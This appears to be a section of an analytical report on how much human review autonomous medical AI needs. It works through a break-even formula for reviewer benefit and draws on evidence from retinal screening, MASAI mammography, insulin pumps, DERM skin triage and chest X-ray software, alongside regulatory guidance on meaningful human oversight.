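The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat used a simpler division in its *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, which covers federal administrative decisions, not bedside care. A system could decide without direct human involvement at the two lower impact levels, but a person had to make the final decision at the two higher levels. The government amended the directive in June 2025, according to its *Progress on AI in government*. A November 2024 draft, *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, kept the division but added that people should take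 part in quality assurance and be able to override decisions at the lower levels.

The schemes disagree most about low-risk uses. Canada accepted that nobody would look at individual cases, while Kandikatla and Radeljić want continuous human supervision even there, which could take more effort than the task is worth. Their scheme is also ambiguous about medium risk, which it lists under both supervision and review before action. For the highest-risk uses, which it labels red, only the traffic-light scheme recommends that clinicians avoid them until there is formal evidence and governance. These include autonomous prescribing and unsupervised triage. Avoiding them seems the better response when nobody knows how often a program fails, because review by someone who doesn't know how it fails is a weak substitute for testing it.

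Zhu and colleagues also argue that the tier should change with the patient. Booking a follow-up visit is usually low-risk, but it becomes riskier if the patient has recently had low blood pressure or has worsening kidney function. They want the software to withhold a recommendation when critical information is missing, such as a recent potassium result before an increase in certain heart failure drugs. Their framework is conceptual, and they report no system in use and no patient outcomes. Kandikatla and Radeljić likewise illustrate their scheme with scenarios. Neither team measured whether the prescribed oversight reduces harm.

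### When waiting for a person is dangerous

Requiring more human review for higher-risk decisions works well when those decisions can wait. A radiologist can take a day or two over a mammogram without much effect on the patient's chances. But an implanted defibrillator that detects a lethal heart rhythm delivers a shock without human approval. A wrong decision could kill the patient, which puts the device at the top of any risk scale, yet the patient would probably die before a cardiologist could approve the shock.

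Kandikatla and Radeljić concede that review can cause harmful delays in medical emergencies, but they still ask for human confirmation or full human authority when a self-driving car has to avoid a collision. At 50 km/h a car covers about 14 metres a second, so a passenger asked to confirm the braking would often respond too late to prevent the crash. It is a mistake to treat urgency as another reason for review. *A comprehensive survey of AI agents in healthcare* places direct interventions and time-critical actions together in its top risk tier. That is reasonable as a warning about harm, but a hospital that required approval for everything in that tier would delay the decisions where delay does the most harm. Emergencies also leave little time for the independent review that the FDA's exemption depends on.

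Hospitals also need to decide what a system does when no reviewer is available. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), in its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), recommends human approval for high-stakes or irreversible actions, such as final decisions in health care. If human supervisors are unreachable, it recommends that the system deny the action by default. That is safe when software is about to delete a database, but in medicine doing nothing may be more dangerous than acting, so a hospital has to set the default separately for each action. For example, an insulin pump that loses contact with its supervisor might stop increasing the dose but still reduce it when the patient's blood sugar is falling.

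There are options between full review and none. The American Medical Association (AMA) describes two of them in *CPT Appendix S*, a classification of medical AI for billing codes that its editorial panel revised in May 2026. In the first, the software must allow a reasonable opportunity to cancel an action before it happens, for example by sending an alert. A hospital could give a pharmacist ten minutes to stop a dose change, which would keep the delay short but protect the patient only if somebody reads the alerts. In the second, the software starts the treatment and continues unless a physician intervenes, and a physician reviews the results over many such actions.

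When a decision can't wait even a few minutes for approval, people have to oversee it beforehand and afterwards. A pump that adjusts insulin every five minutes makes 288 adjustments a day, and no nurse could approve them all. Before the pump is used, doctors and engineers can set a maximum dose, exclude patients for whom it is unsafe, and test it thoroughly. Afterwards they can audit its records. This arrangement can meet the tracking and tracing conditions. High-risk software still needs more human effort than low-risk software, but in urgent cases little of that effort can go into approving individual decisions.

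Zhu and colleagues want clinicians in command of critical events such as shock, with explicit emergency routes. The response can still be fast on a hospital ward, where the software's job is to call a team that can arrive within minutes, but a patient at home may have no team to call.

Waiting can also be dangerous outside emergencies when there are too few specialists. If a rural clinic had to send every retinal photograph to an eye doctor for approval, some patients might wait months for screening or never get it. *Patient expectations for artificial intelligence transparency and agency* proposes a framework for deciding what to tell patients about AI, and it separates intermediate from high risk partly by the risk of the alternative without AI. The choice of oversight should also take this into account, by comparing unreviewed software with the care patients would actually get without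 it, which may be worse than a specialist's prompt attention.

### When a reviewer reduces errors

Suppose the decision can wait. Review may still increase the number of errors, as the earlier arithmetic about overrides showed, and the same quantities give the point at which it starts to help. Let *p* be the system's error rate (earlier *e*), *c* the share of errors that the reviewer corrects, and *f* the share of correct outputs that the reviewer overturns (earlier *w*). The error rate after review is

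*p* × (1 − *c*) + (1 − *p*) × *f*.

Review reduces errors only if this is smaller than *p*, which means that (1 − *p*) × *f* must be smaller than *p* × *c*. Rearranging gives the break-even point:

*p* > *f* / (*c* + *f*).

Suppose a reviewer catches 40% of errors and overturns 1% of correct outputs. Review then reduces errors only if the system's error rate is above the break-even point of 0.01/0.41, or about 2.4%. If the system errs in 5% of cases, 10,000 outputs contain 500 errors. The reviewer corrects 200 of them and introduces 95 new ones, so the error rate falls to 3.95%. If the system errs in only 1% of cases, the reviewer corrects 40 errors and introduces 99, so the error rate rises to 1.59%.

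Non-medical experiments show that this can happen. In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025), people who saw the predictions of a lie-detection model that was right 90% of the time were themselves right only 76% of the time. Some planning models exclude this possibility. *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (2026) assumes that reviewers are always correct to study other features of the problem. Under that assumption, *c* is 100% and *f* is zero, so review helps whenever the system makes any errors.

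The two reviewer rates usually rise together. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) treats checking as a signal detection problem, like hearing a faint sound in noise, and warns that a test which counts only caught errors rewards reviewers for being suspicious. A hospital that praised reviewers for catching errors might raise *c* from 40% to 60% but also raise *f* from 1% to 3%. The reviewers would seem more diligent, but the break-even error rate would double to about 4.8%. To judge whether review is worthwhile, a hospital has to count the correct outputs that reviewers overturn as well as the errors they catch.

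The formula also assumes that rejecting a wrong output produces a correct one. This is true when there are only two possible answers. But a pharmacist who notices a wrong dose may replace it with another wrong dose, so *c* should count only the errors that end up corrected.

Since the break-even point applies to any group of cases, a hospital can limit review to the groups where errors are common. *The AI Act and the MDR post-market requirements for semiautonomous AI SaMD*, a case study of software for prostate scans, describes a design that sends uncertain inputs to manual review. Suppose the software makes 100 errors in 10,000 cases and marks 1,000 cases as uncertain, including 60 of the errors. If the illustrative reviewer checks only the uncertain cases, she corrects 24 errors and introduces about nine, which leaves about 85. Checking every case would leave 159 errors and take ten times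 the work. The benefit disappears if the software marks its errors as uncertain no more often than its correct results.

### Weighting errors by harm

So far every error has counted the same. Suppose instead that an error by the system does *h* times as much harm as an error that the reviewer introduces. Review then reduces total harm if

*p* > *f* / (*f* + *h* × *c*).

Review can be justified even when it increases the number of errors, if the errors it prevents are more serious than those it adds. For example, a hospital might consider one missed tumour as bad as ten needless follow-up scans. If the software's errors are all missed tumours and the reviewer's are all needless scans, the break-even error rate with the same reviewer falls from 2.4% to about 0.25%. When the software errs 1% of the time, review still raises the number of errors from 100 to 159 in 10,000 cases. But 40 fewer patients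 have a missed tumour, so the harm falls from the equivalent of 1,000 needless scans to 699.

Review is harder to justify when a wrong override does more harm than an error by the system. If it is ten times as harmful, the break-even error rate rises to 20%. This might be true of a program that correctly recommends early treatment for sepsis, if clinicians sometimes cancel the treatment. Even in the tumour example, review would do more harm than good if 34 or more of the 99 wrong overrides dismissed a tumour that the software had found. Choosing the value of *h* is a moral judgement about how patients' interests compare, and the hospital should record who made it.

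Review also has to be worth its cost. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) derives a condition that also applies to medicine. If all errors cause the same loss, review is worthwhile only when it reduces the error rate by more than the cost of one review divided by the loss from one error. In the example with a 5% error rate, review lowers the rate by 1.05 percentage points, so the loss from an error must be at least 95 times the cost of a review. At three minutes per review, avoiding one error takes almost five hours of a professional's time. Those hours are worthwhile if they prevent a missed cancer, but probably a poor use of a pharmacist's time if they prevent a harmless duplicate prescription.

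### What the formula leaves out

Kandikatla and Radeljić cite a warning that putting people in the decision process can create a "moral crumple zone", in which clinicians and patients take the blame for failures in opaque software. A radiologist who has thirty seconds per scan is in this position. If a reviewer doesn't improve accuracy and the purpose of review is accountability, it is fairer to hold someone accountable who can change or suspend the system, such as the clinical safety officer in the radiology example, than someone who can only sign off on its decisions.

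Patients may also want a person involved for reasons unrelated to error rates. In *Cautious optimism*, a study of public views on medical AI, one participant thought a human should always be in the loop in health care, while another accepted that some individual decisions could be made without oversight. A third wanted to be able to opt in or out at any time. A patient can reasonably want a doctor to read her scan even if the software is slightly more accurate, because she may care about being able to ask questions or about who makes decisions about her body. But the wishes of some patients are a stronger reason to offer them a choice than to require human review for everyone.

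Correlated errors are another problem. The formula uses a single average for *c*, but reviewers may miss the same cases as the software. Suppose that 30 of 80 errors come from blurred images and 50 from subtle tumours, and that the radiologist catches 27 of the first kind and five of the second, or 40% overall. If the manufacturer then fixes the problem with blurred images, he will catch only 10% of the remaining errors, and the break-even error rate will rise from 2.4% to about 9%. A software improvement can thus make review less useful both by leaving fewer errors and by leaving those that people find hardest to catch. Errors are also correlated when the reviewer and the software rely on the same faulty record. If the patient's file omits a drug allergy, both will miss it.

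Some errors leave no trace that a reviewer could detect, so a hospital that counts only known errors will overestimate *c*. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulated US food assistance payments. Raising the chance that AI flagged a detectable error from 60% to 100% increased the number of jurisdictions that met the target for payment errors only from 17 to 21, because there were some types of error it could not detect. Combining AI with ordinary review, which can find errors in cases that AI has not flagged, raised the number to 27. Hospitals could similarly check some of the outputs that look fine against independent evidence, such as a later blood test or a second scan.

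### A provisional choice for different risk levels

These choices use the risk levels from the previous section and assume that the hospital has tested the software on its own patients. They are provisional because the actual values of *p*, *c* and *f* could change them. For example, the case for reviewing every mammogram would weaken if trials showed that software missed very few cancers and that radiologists corrected few of its errors. The high-risk level has two rows because insulin adjustments, unlike mammograms, cannot wait for a reviewer.

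| Risk level and use | Provisional oversight | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Low: renewing a blood pressure drug for a stable patient with recent, normal tests | Audit after action, with escalation to a clinician if data are missing or abnormal | Harm is slow and usually reversible. If errors are rare, checking each renewal could add more than it removes, but one fault could reach many patients, so regular audits are essential. |
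| Medium: screening retinal photographs for diabetic damage | Review before action for positive and uncertain results; audit of a sample of negative results | Reviewing every photograph could delay or prevent screening where specialists are scarce. Missed disease rarely comes to light by itself, so the audit must include patients the software cleared. |
| High, with time to wait: reading mammograms | Review before action for every scan | A short delay does little harm, and a missed cancer is much worse than a needless follow-up. |
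| High, with no time to wait: adjusting insulin through a pump | Supervision with intervention, within dose limits that clinicians set in advance; regular audit | Waiting for approval could itself injure the patient. Safety depends on testing, dose limits and alarms that the patient or a carer can act on. |

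## Results from devices that decide alone or share the work with clinicians

Clinics already use several devices that reduce human review of medical decisions, and the results help to check the provisional choices for each risk level. These devices range from eye screening software that diagnoses patients without a specialist looking at the images to breast screening software that only determines how many radiologists read a scan.

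### Diabetic eye screening without a specialist

Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018), in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*, tested software for detecting diabetic retinopathy, the damage diabetes does to the retina. Treatment works best when doctors find the damage early, but fewer than half of people with diabetes have their eyes examined as often as guidelines recommend. The program, then called IDx-DR and now LumineticsCore, analyzes four photographs taken in a primary care office and reports within seconds whether the patient has more than mild retinopathy. Partly because of this trial, the FDA authorized it in 2018 as the first device in any field of medicine to make a diagnosis without a clinician also interpreting the image.

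In 2017, the trial enrolled 900 adults with diabetes but no known retinopathy at ten primary care sites. Clinic staff who had never photographed an eye took the pictures after four hours of training. Certified photographers then took wider, stereoscopic photographs of the same eyes and scanned them for swelling in the retina. Expert readers in Wisconsin graded the photographs and scans without knowing the software's output. IDx, the manufacturer, paid for the trial, and Abràmoff had founded the company. For that reason, an outside firm locked the software and kept IDx away from it until the data were final.

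Sensitivity, the share of patients with the disease whom the software detected, was 87.2%. Specificity, the share of the other patients whom it correctly cleared, was 90.7%. The targets discussed with the FDA were 85% and 82.5%. The software missed 25 of the 198 people with more than mild retinopathy and wrongly flagged 65 of the 621 others. It did better on severe disease, finding 37 of the 38 patients whose photographs showed damage that threatened their sight.

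An almost identical version had reached 97% sensitivity on a laboratory dataset. Abràmoff and colleagues attribute the drop to a stricter reference standard, less experienced photographers and a less selected group of patients. A clinic that relied on the laboratory figure would have expected the device to miss about six of these 198 patients, but it missed 25. Specialists also miss cases. In earlier studies using the same grading scale, ophthalmologists who examined the eye directly found between 33% and 73% of cases.

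When a photograph is too poor to analyze, the software alerts the operator, who can make up to three attempts. If they all fail, the operator widens the patient's pupils with eye drops and tries up to three more times. Almost a quarter of the patients needed the drops. Of 852 patients, 33 still had no result, and ten of them had more than mild retinopathy. If a clinic sent these ten home, it would find only 173 of 208 diseased patients, or 83%, which is below the trial's target. A clinic therefore has to refer patients with unreadable images to an eye doctor rather than treat a missing result as a negative one.

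The software also screens for only one disease. Eleven patients had an enlarged optic cup, which can be a sign of glaucoma, and the software cleared six of them. It was not designed to detect glaucoma, but a patient who hears that her screening was normal may assume that her eyes are healthy and skip a full examination.

*Active Learning Under Expert-Budget Constraints* summarises two later studies. An evaluation of the EyeArt system on 30,405 consecutive screening episodes in England found a sensitivity of 95.7% for retinopathy that needed referral. In ACCESS, a randomised trial, autonomous screening raised the share of young people with diabetes who completed their screening to 100%. These studies measured accuracy and attendance, but a completed screening saves a patient's sight only if she then sees an eye doctor.

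Manufacturers still run new trials for new products. *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy* (Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues, 2026) compared a competing system, AEYE-DS, with expert readers in three prospective studies of more than 1,200 patients. *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system* describes a 2023 study at eight clinics, in which the maker of LumineticsCore tested a version with a handheld camera. The 2017 results could not be assumed to apply to this version because its cheaper camera photographs less of the retina and with less contrast. The manufacturer reports that more than 1,000 US clinics use its system, according to *Artificial intelligence in retinal care*.

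### Liability for a missed diagnosis

Primary care doctors who use this software usually cannot check its diagnosis because they are not trained to read retinal photographs. Abràmoff told the AMA that these doctors are in effect outsourcing the eye examination, so the software's creator should be liable for its performance. *Lessons Learned About Autonomous AI*, which he wrote with Tobey and Char, makes the creator's liability part of the definition of autonomous AI. IDx, the manufacturer, bought insurance to cover injuries to patients, according to Imaging Technology News, and accepts liability in its contracts. *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* calls this arrangement exceptional.

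The American Medical Association's policy is that developers of autonomous clinical AI must accept liability for system failures and misdiagnoses, for example by carrying insurance (reprinted in Gold, 2026, *Medical Staff Oversight of Hospital Augmented Intelligence*). This policy doesn't bind manufacturers or courts.

In *Autonomous AI systems in the face of liability, regulations and costs* (2023), Saenz, Harned and colleagues, including Abràmoff, expect courts to favour physicians who follow a rigorously validated system, though they concede that only lawsuits will settle the matter. They also point out that a manufacturer can negotiate a cap on what it owes a hospital, or protection against claims when the hospital is at fault. For instance, if clinic staff fail to refer a patient whose images were unreadable, the manufacturer could argue that its software worked correctly. A manufacturer's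 promise to pay does not by itself satisfy the tracing condition.

### One radiologist or two in breast screening

In traditional screening, two radiologists read each mammogram, but Lund University notes that breast radiologists are in short supply. The Swedish MASAI trial tested whether software could pick out the mammograms that needed only one radiologist. The software, Transpara, gave every mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10, according to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*. The software also marked suspicious areas on the images, but no woman got a result from the software alone.

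*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial's final results. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or standard double reading. After 19 exclusions, the AI-supported group had 53,043 women and the double-reading group had 52,872, according to The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*.

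The researchers began by checking safety in the first 80,033 women. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that AI-supported screening found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.1 for standard reading. Chance could explain that difference (*p* = 0.052), so the researchers treated it only as evidence that detection had not fallen. Radiologists recalled 2.2% of women for further tests in the AI-supported group and 2.0% in the standard-reading group. The false-positive rate was 1.5% in both.

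A later analysis, reported in *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.0 without it, an increase of 29%, while the radiologists' reading workload fell by 44%. Giving every mammogram a single reader would have halved the readings, so a 44% reduction implies that roughly one examination in eight still went to two radiologists.

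The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnose before the next screening round or within two years of the last one. The rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI-supported group and 1.76 in the standard group. The trial aimed to rule out an increase of 20% or more. The ratio of the two rates was 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18, so the trial met its aim by a small margin. The interval also includes 1, so the trial did not establish a reduction. ecancer reported that AI support reduces these diagnoses by 12%, which is a stronger claim than the data support. According to Diagnostic Imaging (2026), Gommers and colleagues noted that the study was too small to show superiority.

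The other results mostly favoured the software. Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI support and 73.8% without, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups. The AI-supported group also had fewer invasive interval cancers (75 against 89) and fewer large ones (38 against 48), although Gommers and colleagues report these counts only descriptively.

The gain in sensitivity may overstate the benefit, because the trial in effect calculated sensitivity as the share of all screen-detected and interval cancers that were found at screening. This share rises whenever screening finds more tumours, even ones that would never have made the woman ill. AI-supported screening found about 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women but reduced interval cancers by only about 0.2 per 1,000. Some of the remaining extra tumours would have turned up at a later screening, and some might never have caused harm. The European Cancer Prevention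 Organization's panel considers a real benefit more likely, because most of the extra cancers were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes. That is plausible, but only longer follow-up can confirm it.

MASAI does not show that the remaining radiologist is unnecessary. In Norwegian screening data, the version of Transpara that MASAI used gave the top score of 10 to 87.1% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening. The other 12.9% scored 9 or lower, and a programme that let the software clear all mammograms with those scores on its own would have missed them. A newer version gave the top score to 93.5% of screen-detected cancers, but both versions gave it to about 45% of interval cancers. There is good evidence for dropping the second reader when the score is low, but there is still good reason to have a radiologist read every mammogram.

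### Insulin pumps that adjust the dose every few minutes

People with type 1 diabetes have to replace the insulin their bodies no longer make. Too little lets their blood sugar rise, and too much can make them lose consciousness. Automated insulin delivery connects a glucose sensor under the skin to a pump, and software sets the dose. *Sex Differences in Continuous Glucose Monitoring Metrics and Glucose Variability* describes one such system, the MiniMed 780G, which adjusts the background supply of insulin every five minutes and gives extra doses when blood sugar is too high. People oversee these systems through limits, alarms and a way to return to manual control, rather than by approving each dose.

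Some of the limits on automated insulin dosing are in the settings. The MiniMed 780G aims for a glucose level of 100, 110 or 120 mg/dL, and a higher target leaves more room for error. Automated systems can also suspend insulin as glucose approaches the lower threshold, according to *The Impact of Insulin Pump Therapy on Glycemic Regulation*. Users still have to enter meals into the MiniMed, because its software cannot detect that they are about to eat. CamAPS HX, a fully automated system, works without this information, but users can strengthen or weaken its dosing with functions called "Boost" and "Ease Off". *Lived experience of fully closed-loop insulin delivery in adolescents* reports that researchers told the 24 teenagers in a trial not to use these functions routinely.

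Alarms tell the patient or a carer when blood sugar is too high or too low, so they can give sugar, inject insulin or stop the pump. But the alarm relies on the same sensor as the dosing software. *Automated insulin delivery in older adults with type 1 diabetes* warns that some drugs, including the common painkiller acetaminophen (paracetamol), may make the sensor read too high. The software could then give too much insulin while the low-glucose alarm stayed silent. A finger-prick blood test would reveal the error because it does not depend on the sensor.

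If the automation fails, existing systems return to a background insulin dose that the user or clinician programmed in advance, according to *Toward a Personalized Basal Tuner for Detecting Basal Rate Inaccuracies*. The Omnipod 5 also does this when blood sugar has stayed high for a set time. If nobody has updated the programmed dose since the patient's needs changed, switching to manual mode can leave her blood sugar too high or too low for hours. Clinicians therefore need to keep checking this setting, even though the patient may rarely use it.

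*Automated basal insulin delivery versus multiple daily injections in type 1 diabetes* reports a six-month randomised trial that compared two older MiniMed systems with several injections a day in patients aged 2 to 80 at 32 centres. Among the 110 patients whose blood sugar was poorly controlled at the start, automation lowered HbA1c, a measure of average blood sugar over recent months, by 0.7 percentage points more than injections did. Among the 142 with better control, it reduced the time spent below 70 mg/dL by 4.8 percentage points, or about 70 minutes a day. The rate of severe low blood sugar with automation was 1.82 episodes per 100 patient-years, or about one episode in a group this size. Comparing the risk of such rare events would require a trial with far more patients.

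The trial also did not test automation alone, because some patients who injected insulin had no continuous glucose monitor. Studies of older adults better isolate the software's effect, because they compared automated systems with pumps and sensors that lacked automatic dosing. In these studies, automation increased the time patients' glucose stayed in the target range by about 6 to 10 percentage points, without increasing serious adverse events. Episodes of severe low blood sugar still occurred, including three in one trial. A pump failure can also lead to ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acids in the blood caused by a lack of insulin.

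A small trial in people with type 2 diabetes who needed dialysis shows why the fallback deserves as much attention as the software. The 26 participants spent 52.8% of their time in the target glucose range with full automation and 37.7% with conventional treatment. *Automated Insulin Delivery for Patients with Type 2 Diabetes* reports one episode of severe low blood sugar during the automated period, which occurred while the algorithm was not running. One episode proves little, but a hospital that counted only errors made by the running software would have missed it.

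### Software that discharges patients with skin lesions

In England, software can now discharge some patients whose family doctor suspected skin cancer. A staff member photographs the lesion through a magnifying lens attached to a smartphone, and a program called DERM assigns it to one of several types. If the lesion has features of more than one type, DERM selects the more serious. If DERM classifies the lesion as benign, the patient leaves the urgent cancer pathway with written advice to come back if the lesion changes. A dermatologist reviews all suspected cancers and pre-cancers.

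The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) advises England's National Health Service (NHS) on treatments and devices. NICE's *Artificial intelligence (AI) technologies for assessing and triaging skin lesions* (2025) allows the NHS to use DERM for three years while researchers collect more evidence. In one study that NICE considered, DERM detected 94% of cancers, and dermatologists working from images detected 97%. In another, DERM detected 96%, and dermatologists who saw patients in person detected 93.8%. Neither study tested whether the methods were equivalent.

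NICE's outside reviewers estimated that having a professional check DERM's results could raise sensitivity from 95% to around 98%. About 6% of urgent referrals turn out to be cancer, so among 10,000 patients the check would reduce missed cancers from about 30 to 12. But human reviewers at two hospitals overturned 40% to 50% of the discharges DERM had proposed, and most of those patients could not have had cancer. This is the trade-off in the break-even rule, and here a wrong override usually leads to an unnecessary appointment.

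In *Real-world diagnostic performance of artificial intelligence in skin cancer screening* (2026), Earnshaw, Cheung and colleagues followed the first 1,230 lesions that DERM assessed at a hospital department in north-west England. A dermatologist checked every discharge it proposed. Excluding images that the software could not analyze, dermatologists remotely reviewed 311 cases. They discharged 231 and sent 80 to a clinic, where doctors found four cancers that DERM had classified as benign, or one for every 20 patients sent. Three were basal cell carcinomas, which rarely spread, and one was a squamous cell carcinoma, which is more dangerous. Earnshaw and colleagues conclude that removing human review may be premature.

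The study also found that DERM had a sensitivity of 95.3% and dermatologists 88.5%, but this comparison is of limited use. It covers only lesions that dermatologists found suspicious enough to biopsy, even when cancer was not their first diagnosis. It also leaves out the 231 cases that both the software and a reviewer had cleared, so any cancers among them would remain unknown.

The NHS is still expanding autonomous use. Stanciuc (2026), in *NHS South East rolls out skin cancer AI that discharges patients alone*, reports that all 18 NHS trusts in South East England are adopting DERM from autumn 2026, in a three-year programme covering another 9 million people. Twenty-five trusts already used it. According to the manufacturer, Skin Analytics, DERM finds about 98% of skin cancers and is right 99.5% of the time when it rules cancer out. The second figure is high partly because about 94% of referred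 patients don't have cancer.

NHS England's *AI based skin lesion analysis technology* recommends that hospitals get the patient's informed consent first. It also recommends that they consider starting with a second human read and moving to autonomous use once they have "local confidence" in their procedures, but it sets no minimum number of cases or maximum error rate for that step. NICE and NHS England both want a professional to keep checking the results for people with black or brown skin. Skin Analytics reported no missed cancers in this group, but the numbers were small, and in the two studies that reported skin colour, at most 1% of participants had black skin.

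Southampton Clinical Trials Unit's *REAL-DERM* describes a study that has not yet begun. It will compare autonomous DERM with a version that includes remote human review and with two kinds of care without AI, in at least 200,000 patients. NHS and university researchers will analyze the results independently of Skin Analytics. They will not assign patients at random, so they will have to allow for differences between hospitals, such as staffing and waiting times. Software will have discharged many more patients before the results are available.

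### Chest X-rays and the need for a signature

The United Kingdom lets software discharge a patient with a suspected skin cancer but not sign off a normal chest X-ray, even though the work is similar. Nash, Vaz and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence*, explain that the country's regulations on medical radiation require a human to sign the final report, which makes autonomous reporting illegal. Because the difference comes from the use of radiation, it is little guide to which software's errors would be worse. The European Union has no such obstacle at the product approval stage, and ChestLink, made by the company Oxipit, has a class IIb certificate for reporting X-rays with no abnormality.

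There are also medical reasons for caution. Studies of software that clears normal X-rays have reported sensitivities above 99% but specificities of only 28% to 67%. If 200 of 1,000 X-rays are abnormal, software with that accuracy would wrongly clear about two of them and correctly clear between 224 and 536 of the 800 normal ones. Radiologists would still have to read the rest. "Normal" also has no agreed definition, since changes expected after an operation would be alarming in a healthy young patient. A lifelong smoker who is coughing and losing weight may need a more detailed scan even if the X-ray is clear.

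### Features that made less review defensible

The systems with the best case for less human review tend to have a narrow task, a standard for measuring errors, a safe default and a way to reach a person.

| System | Task | How errors come to light | Default in doubtful cases or failures | Route to a person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retinal screening | Detect more than mild retinopathy | Experts grade better photographs | Retake the image, then refer | An eye doctor sees patients who test positive |
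| MASAI | Choose one or two readers and mark findings | Biopsies and later interval cancers | Two radiologists read high-risk scans | A radiologist reads every scan |
| Insulin delivery | Adjust insulin towards a set target | Glucose readings, finger-prick tests | Return to a programmed dose | The patient or a carer can take over |
| DERM | Separate benign lesions from possible cancers | Biopsies, but rarely of cleared lesions | Select the more serious type | A dermatologist reviews suspicious lesions |

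A device with a narrow task is safe only if someone screens out unsuitable patients. DERM, for example, is not meant for lesions on the palms or soles or lesions hidden by hair, and about a quarter of the lesions on the urgent pathway are ineligible. The person who photographs the lesion therefore makes a medical judgement before the software is used, and an audit of only the software's outputs would not detect mistakes at this stage.

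Retinal screening has the strongest standard for measuring errors, because the trial's experts graded patients the software had cleared as well as those it had flagged. Checking cleared patients is much harder once a system is in routine use, because doctors have no reason to biopsy a lesion that everyone believes is benign.

Software that refers every doubtful case by default is safe only if specialists can see those patients soon. If the extra referrals fill the clinic, patients who do have cancer wait longer, and the cautious setting shifts the harm to them.

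Patients also have unequal access to a clinician. A patient with a positive result sees a specialist automatically, but one whom the software has wrongly cleared must notice that something is wrong and ask for help after being told she is fine. Nash and colleagues propose that radiologists read a random sample of the X-rays that software reports as normal, and dermatologists could do the same for cleared lesions. The sample would have to be large. If 0.5% of cleared patients have cancer, a sample of 500 would contain two or three cancers on average. If the software began missing twice as many, the sample would contain about five, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Hospitals could find more of these errors by checking cancer records for everyone the software has discharged.

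## Making human review effective

A human reviewer needs to correct wrong outputs without overriding many correct ones. How well she does this depends on her skill and on conditions the hospital controls. The same radiologist may catch most errors on a quiet morning with the patient's earlier scans open, but very few at the end of a list of two hundred cases.

### What a reviewer needs

Two European data protection authorities published advice on these conditions in 2025. The Dutch Data Protection Authority's *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a consultation document from March, addresses how much a person must contribute before a decision legally stops counting as solely automated. *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025), from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees the EU's own institutions, defines oversight as effective only if it has a tangible, positive effect on outcomes.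 A doctor who studies every case carefully but makes as many outputs worse as she corrects might meet the Dutch threshold but not the EDPS's definition.

Both say the reviewer should have the authority to change the result, in practice as well as on paper. The Dutch authority gives the example of a manager who sees at once that software has linked a performance alert to the wrong employee, but has never been told how to change anything in the system. A radiologist is in a similar position if the software's output goes straight into surgical booking regardless of what she writes.

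The reviewer also needs to be competent. The Dutch authority suggests checking whether reviewers could make the decision without the software, and whether they know how it reaches its results and how often it is wrong. By that test, a primary care doctor's signature on a retinal screening result would add nothing. Few doctors are also experts in software, and when a reviewer is not, the authority proposes a team of clinicians and colleagues who understand the algorithm.

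Neither the Dutch authority nor the EDPS sets a minimum review time per case. The Dutch authority holds that no single figure would suit every decision, and recommends testing how long reviewers need before the system goes live. Even when reviewers are given enough time, volume targets can lead them to rush. The EDPS cites Robodebt, an Australian scheme that matched tax records against welfare claims and sent debt notices. Employees were formally responsible for validating the notices, but many processed them without proper review because management rewarded volume.

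A reviewer who has only the software's input data can check how the software reached its result but not whether the data are correct. The Dutch authority therefore asks whether reviewers have more information than the algorithm and whether they may contact the person concerned. In medicine, this information could include an earlier scan, a physical examination or the patient's own account of symptoms. Such information would have helped the woman whose record included her pet's medicine.

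Finally, reviewers must be able to disagree with the system without fear of punishment. Both bodies describe Poland's public employment service, which used an algorithm from 2014 to 2019 to sort job seekers into three categories. Advisers could change the result but rarely did. Their handbook said that the system recorded every change, and a trainer warned that the ministry would check. The Dutch authority wants reviewers to be protected from punishment for honest mistakes but still subject to quality checks.

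The EDPS adds the condition that reviewers must want to protect the person affected. It cites an experiment in which 1,400 professionals in hiring and lending did not tend to prefer fair recommendations over unfair ones and tended to put the company's interests first. An insurance reviewer could have time, training and full authority and still approve every denial because she believes her job is to save money.

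The Dutch Data Protection Authority's *Samenvatting Consultatie Betekenisvolle Menselijke Tussenkomst* (2025) reports that respondents to the consultation on its draft guidance wanted practical examples and clarity about the document's legal status. The authority published the final guidance in July 2025. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention* (2025), the guidance calls for manageable workloads, real authority to override decisions, and continuing measurement, including of override rates.

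### Articles 14 and 26 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act turns some of these conditions into duties, which apply to medical devices from August 2028. Article 14 concerns the design of the system and so falls mainly on the manufacturer. In the July 2026 text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the manufacturer must supply a high-risk system in a way that enables the people overseeing it, as appropriate and proportionate, to:

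1. understand its capacities and limitations, and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance;
2. remain aware of automation bias;
3. interpret its output correctly;
4. decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
5. intervene, or stop it so that it halts in a safe state.

The safe state depends on the device. Scan-reading software can simply stop, but an insulin pump has to fall back on its programmed dose.

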